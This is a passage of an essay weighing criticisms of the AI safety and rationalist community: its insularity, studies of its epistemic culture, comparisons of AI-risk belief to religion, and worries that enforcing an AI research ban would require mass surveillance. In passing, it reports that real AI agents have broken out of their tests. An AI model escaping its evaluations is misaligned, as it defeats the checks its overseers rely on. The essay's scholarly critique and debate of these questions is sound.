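| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ninety more writers from the same circle add almost nothing. Nobody has measured the real correlation. These writers disagree openly about dates and about whether anyone should build superintelligence, so the correlation is probably well below 1 on those questions. It may be higher on the assumptions they all share. One way to lower it is to ask people what they think before they hear from their friends. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked experts in the field not to defer to other people's opinions.

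People in the field defend their closeness as efficient. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, so waiting for a conference to review a paper loses valuable time. Researchers who skip outside review for this reason still lose the corrections that outsiders would have made. When the AI researcher David Krueger once asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

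A better reply is that many people outside the circle are worried too. Alexander points out that 72% of the researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues wanted more priority for AI safety research. The idea is also older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines became more capable, "the dominance of the machine" would come closer. Many of the AI experts surveyed in 2025 shared the worry without knowing the rationalists' vocabulary. Agreement between people who reached the worry by different routes is much stronger evidence than agreement between bloggers who share an office. But it mostly supports the general worry, not the particular dates or probabilities that the bloggers give.

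### What scholars have found

In the academic paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) call the circle an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They open with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career with the movement's help and goes to work on language models. In her spare time she reads safety research on the movement's forums. They then examine four things that keep the community going: its forums and career advice, its forecasts, its research, and its prize competitions.

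This account explains how a belief can spread through friendships, jobs and reading lists without anybody testing it, but a belief that spreads this way can still be true. Medical students also get their textbooks, friends and jobs from one profession, and most of what they learn is true. The paper reasonably argues that people need to understand the community's culture to evaluate its claims, but they still have to examine the claims themselves.

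The response on LessWrong did little to refute the charge of insularity. When a member posted the paper's abstract and introduction, the post drew only three comments. One commenter found the introduction hard to read and couldn't find its main point, another comment explained that the member hadn't written the paper, and the third suggested formatting improvements.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations in some detail. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The measure is also harsh on new papers, which nobody has had time to replicate. It would be fairer to check the same papers again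 after two years, alongside ordinary machine learning papers of the same age.

Critics of the AI safety world also tend to keep to themselves. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who wrote papers with whom at twelve major conferences. They sorted 6,442 papers into "safety", which includes work on extinction risk, and "ethics", which covers present harms such as bias. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. Safety researchers were only slightly more closed, with 73.5% of their collaborations inside their own field, compared with 68.2% for ethics researchers. The study leaves out blogs, forums and papers that never reached a conference, where the circle Duncan describes does much of its work.

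Sending more work to ordinary journals might not fix the problem either. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors of the special issue that included Ahmed's paper thought that a few powerful industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish. If they are right, the most useful reviewers would be people who depend on neither the companies nor the safety movement's donors.

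### AI risk as a religion

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made an early version of the religious comparison in his talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) reports that he called fear of AI "Religion 2.0", a faith that offers immortality and a God that people build.

The rationalists' winter Solstice is the best evidence for the resemblance to religion. Duncan describes the December 2025 event, where nearly five hundred people, some of them from AI organisations, filled a music hall in Berkeley. A choir sang, and the chandeliers went dark one by one. At the darkest point the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the audience that he didn't think "we're gonna make it". Arnold helps to run LessWrong and has called himself a kind of "village priest". Scholars have noticed religious themes on the forum too. *Existential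 Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) cites research by Singler on Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it.

The philosopher Émile Torres also calls these beliefs a secular religion. Ozy Brennan, who writes the rationalist blog Thing of Things, replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that atheists have long found meaning in trying to improve the world, and that if this is enough to make a religion, "I'm all for religion".

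Even if warnings about AI resemble religious ones, the resemblance may be only weak evidence against them. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student's essay on an effective altruist forum, argues that it should make people trust the warnings less, but leaves open how much less. Bayes' theorem suggests very little, because a true warning of extinction would also sound like a religious one. If 90% of false warnings and 80% of true ones resemble religious warnings, someone who gave a warning a 10% chance of being true should lower that to about 9% after noticing the resemblance.

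The essay also notes that everyone who predicted the world would have ended by now was wrong. That is a fair reason to start out sceptical, but any survivor would see the same record of failure, because nobody would be left to count a prediction that came true. A commenter under *The AI Messiah*, a post on the EA Forum, warns against taking this kind of distrust too far, arguing that someone who gave no weight to her own reasoning would have to think there was a one-in-three chance that she was asleep. The commenter does accept that effective altruists and religious fundamentalists are both willing to trust their own conclusions when most people disagree.

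Critics have called so many people religious that the label no longer identifies a side. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, applies it to the industry, complaining that Elon Musk's SpaceX sold shares on the promise of an all-knowing and all-powerful machine. In The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, Henry Farrell reports that Marc Andreessen called the AI risk movement a "cult", and then describes the accelerationist backlash as a religion too. Calling both movements religions doesn't help anyone decide which is right about whether AI will be dangerous.

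Other critics question the argument itself. Pinker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), complains that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and keep adding doubtful ones. This is a fair objection to any long chain of claims, and a reader can test it by checking each claim. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the unstated assumptions behind fears of extinction. They concluded that regulators should pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people and institutions actually use AI. This focus would help with present harms, but it is a poor guide if the worst outcome is at all likely.

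Cegłowski also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because no experiment could test it. That criticism is weaker now, because researchers have since trained models on different descriptions of AI and measured how they behave, and real AI agents have broken out of their tests. Still, nobody can run an experiment on extinction. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a rationalist tells the Times reporter that people can give a probability to anything, including events that have never happened. But as with Alexander's estimates, there is no record to check probabilities for such events against.

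A better way to tell a forecast from a religious belief is to see how people respond when a predicted date passes. Some religious groups have kept their belief and found a new explanation. The *AI 2027* group has already moved its dates both earlier and later. If 2027 ends without anything close to an automated AI researcher, readers can see whether the group lowers its estimate of the danger as well as changing the date.

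Ian Leslie, a more sympathetic critic, worries about what strong beliefs do to isolated people. In *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* (2025), he admires much of the movement but thinks that its principle of "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on whatever a person finds convincing, can be dangerous in a tight-knit group. He cites Brennan, who knew of about half a dozen groups from the community that had gone badly wrong. These groups are a small share of a movement with tens of thousands of readers, most of whom live nowhere near one. Leslie is therefore warning more about how members live than about what the blogs publish.

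### The charge of authoritarianism

In *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) argues that people who fear AI have turned a thought experiment into plans for mass surveillance. She starts with a 2019 talk in which Nick Bostrom compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most are harmless or mixed, but a black ball would destroy any civilisation that drew it, and nobody could put it back. He said one possible protection was to watch everybody all the time, perhaps with a wearable device called a "freedom tag". He admitted that this carried "huge problems and risks".

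She then turns to a June 2026 report by MIRI's governance team on how governments could detect violations of a ban on advanced AI research. It lists 28 possible methods, including international inspections, polygraphs, sting operations, software that monitors employees, and checks on what users type into AI systems. Weiss-Blatt thinks researchers would live under permanent suspicion, never knowing which colleague was an informant.

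A list of possible methods isn't a plan to use all of them, and arms control treaties already rely on inspections and intelligence. Brennan had earlier defended Yudkowsky against the related charge that his proposed treaty would allow military strikes on countries that broke it, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan answered that governments have weighed such risks since 1945. Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, and Brennan couldn't see how anyone would enforce that without some threat of force. These are good replies to the claim that rationalists are uniquely extreme, but they don't show that the surveillance would be tolerable.

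How many people a ban would affect depends on how hard it is to build dangerous AI. Transformer puts the number of chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 at more than 100,000, which only a few companies can afford. Inspectors could watch those companies and leave everyone else alone. But suppose better methods cut the number of chips needed for the same result to a third each year:

| Years later | Chips needed |
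|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 5 | about 400 |
| 10 | about 2 |

After ten years, inspectors would have to watch anyone with a good computer. To avoid this, a government could also restrict research into better methods, which probably explains why MIRI's list includes checks on researchers' code and documents. Weiss-Blatt's concern therefore gets stronger the longer a ban lasts. Supporters of a slowdown usually want it to last until people solve alignment, but one commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* thought that even a hundred years of work probably wouldn't be enough.

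This affects what people should do about AI but not whether it is dangerous, since a danger can be real even if every known remedy is terrible. Anyone who proposes a long ban should give readers an estimate of how fast the number of chips will fall and a rule for when the monitoring stops. Evidence on how fast the number will fall would show whether inspectors could check only a few large data centres, or whether Weiss-Blatt is right about where the policy leads.
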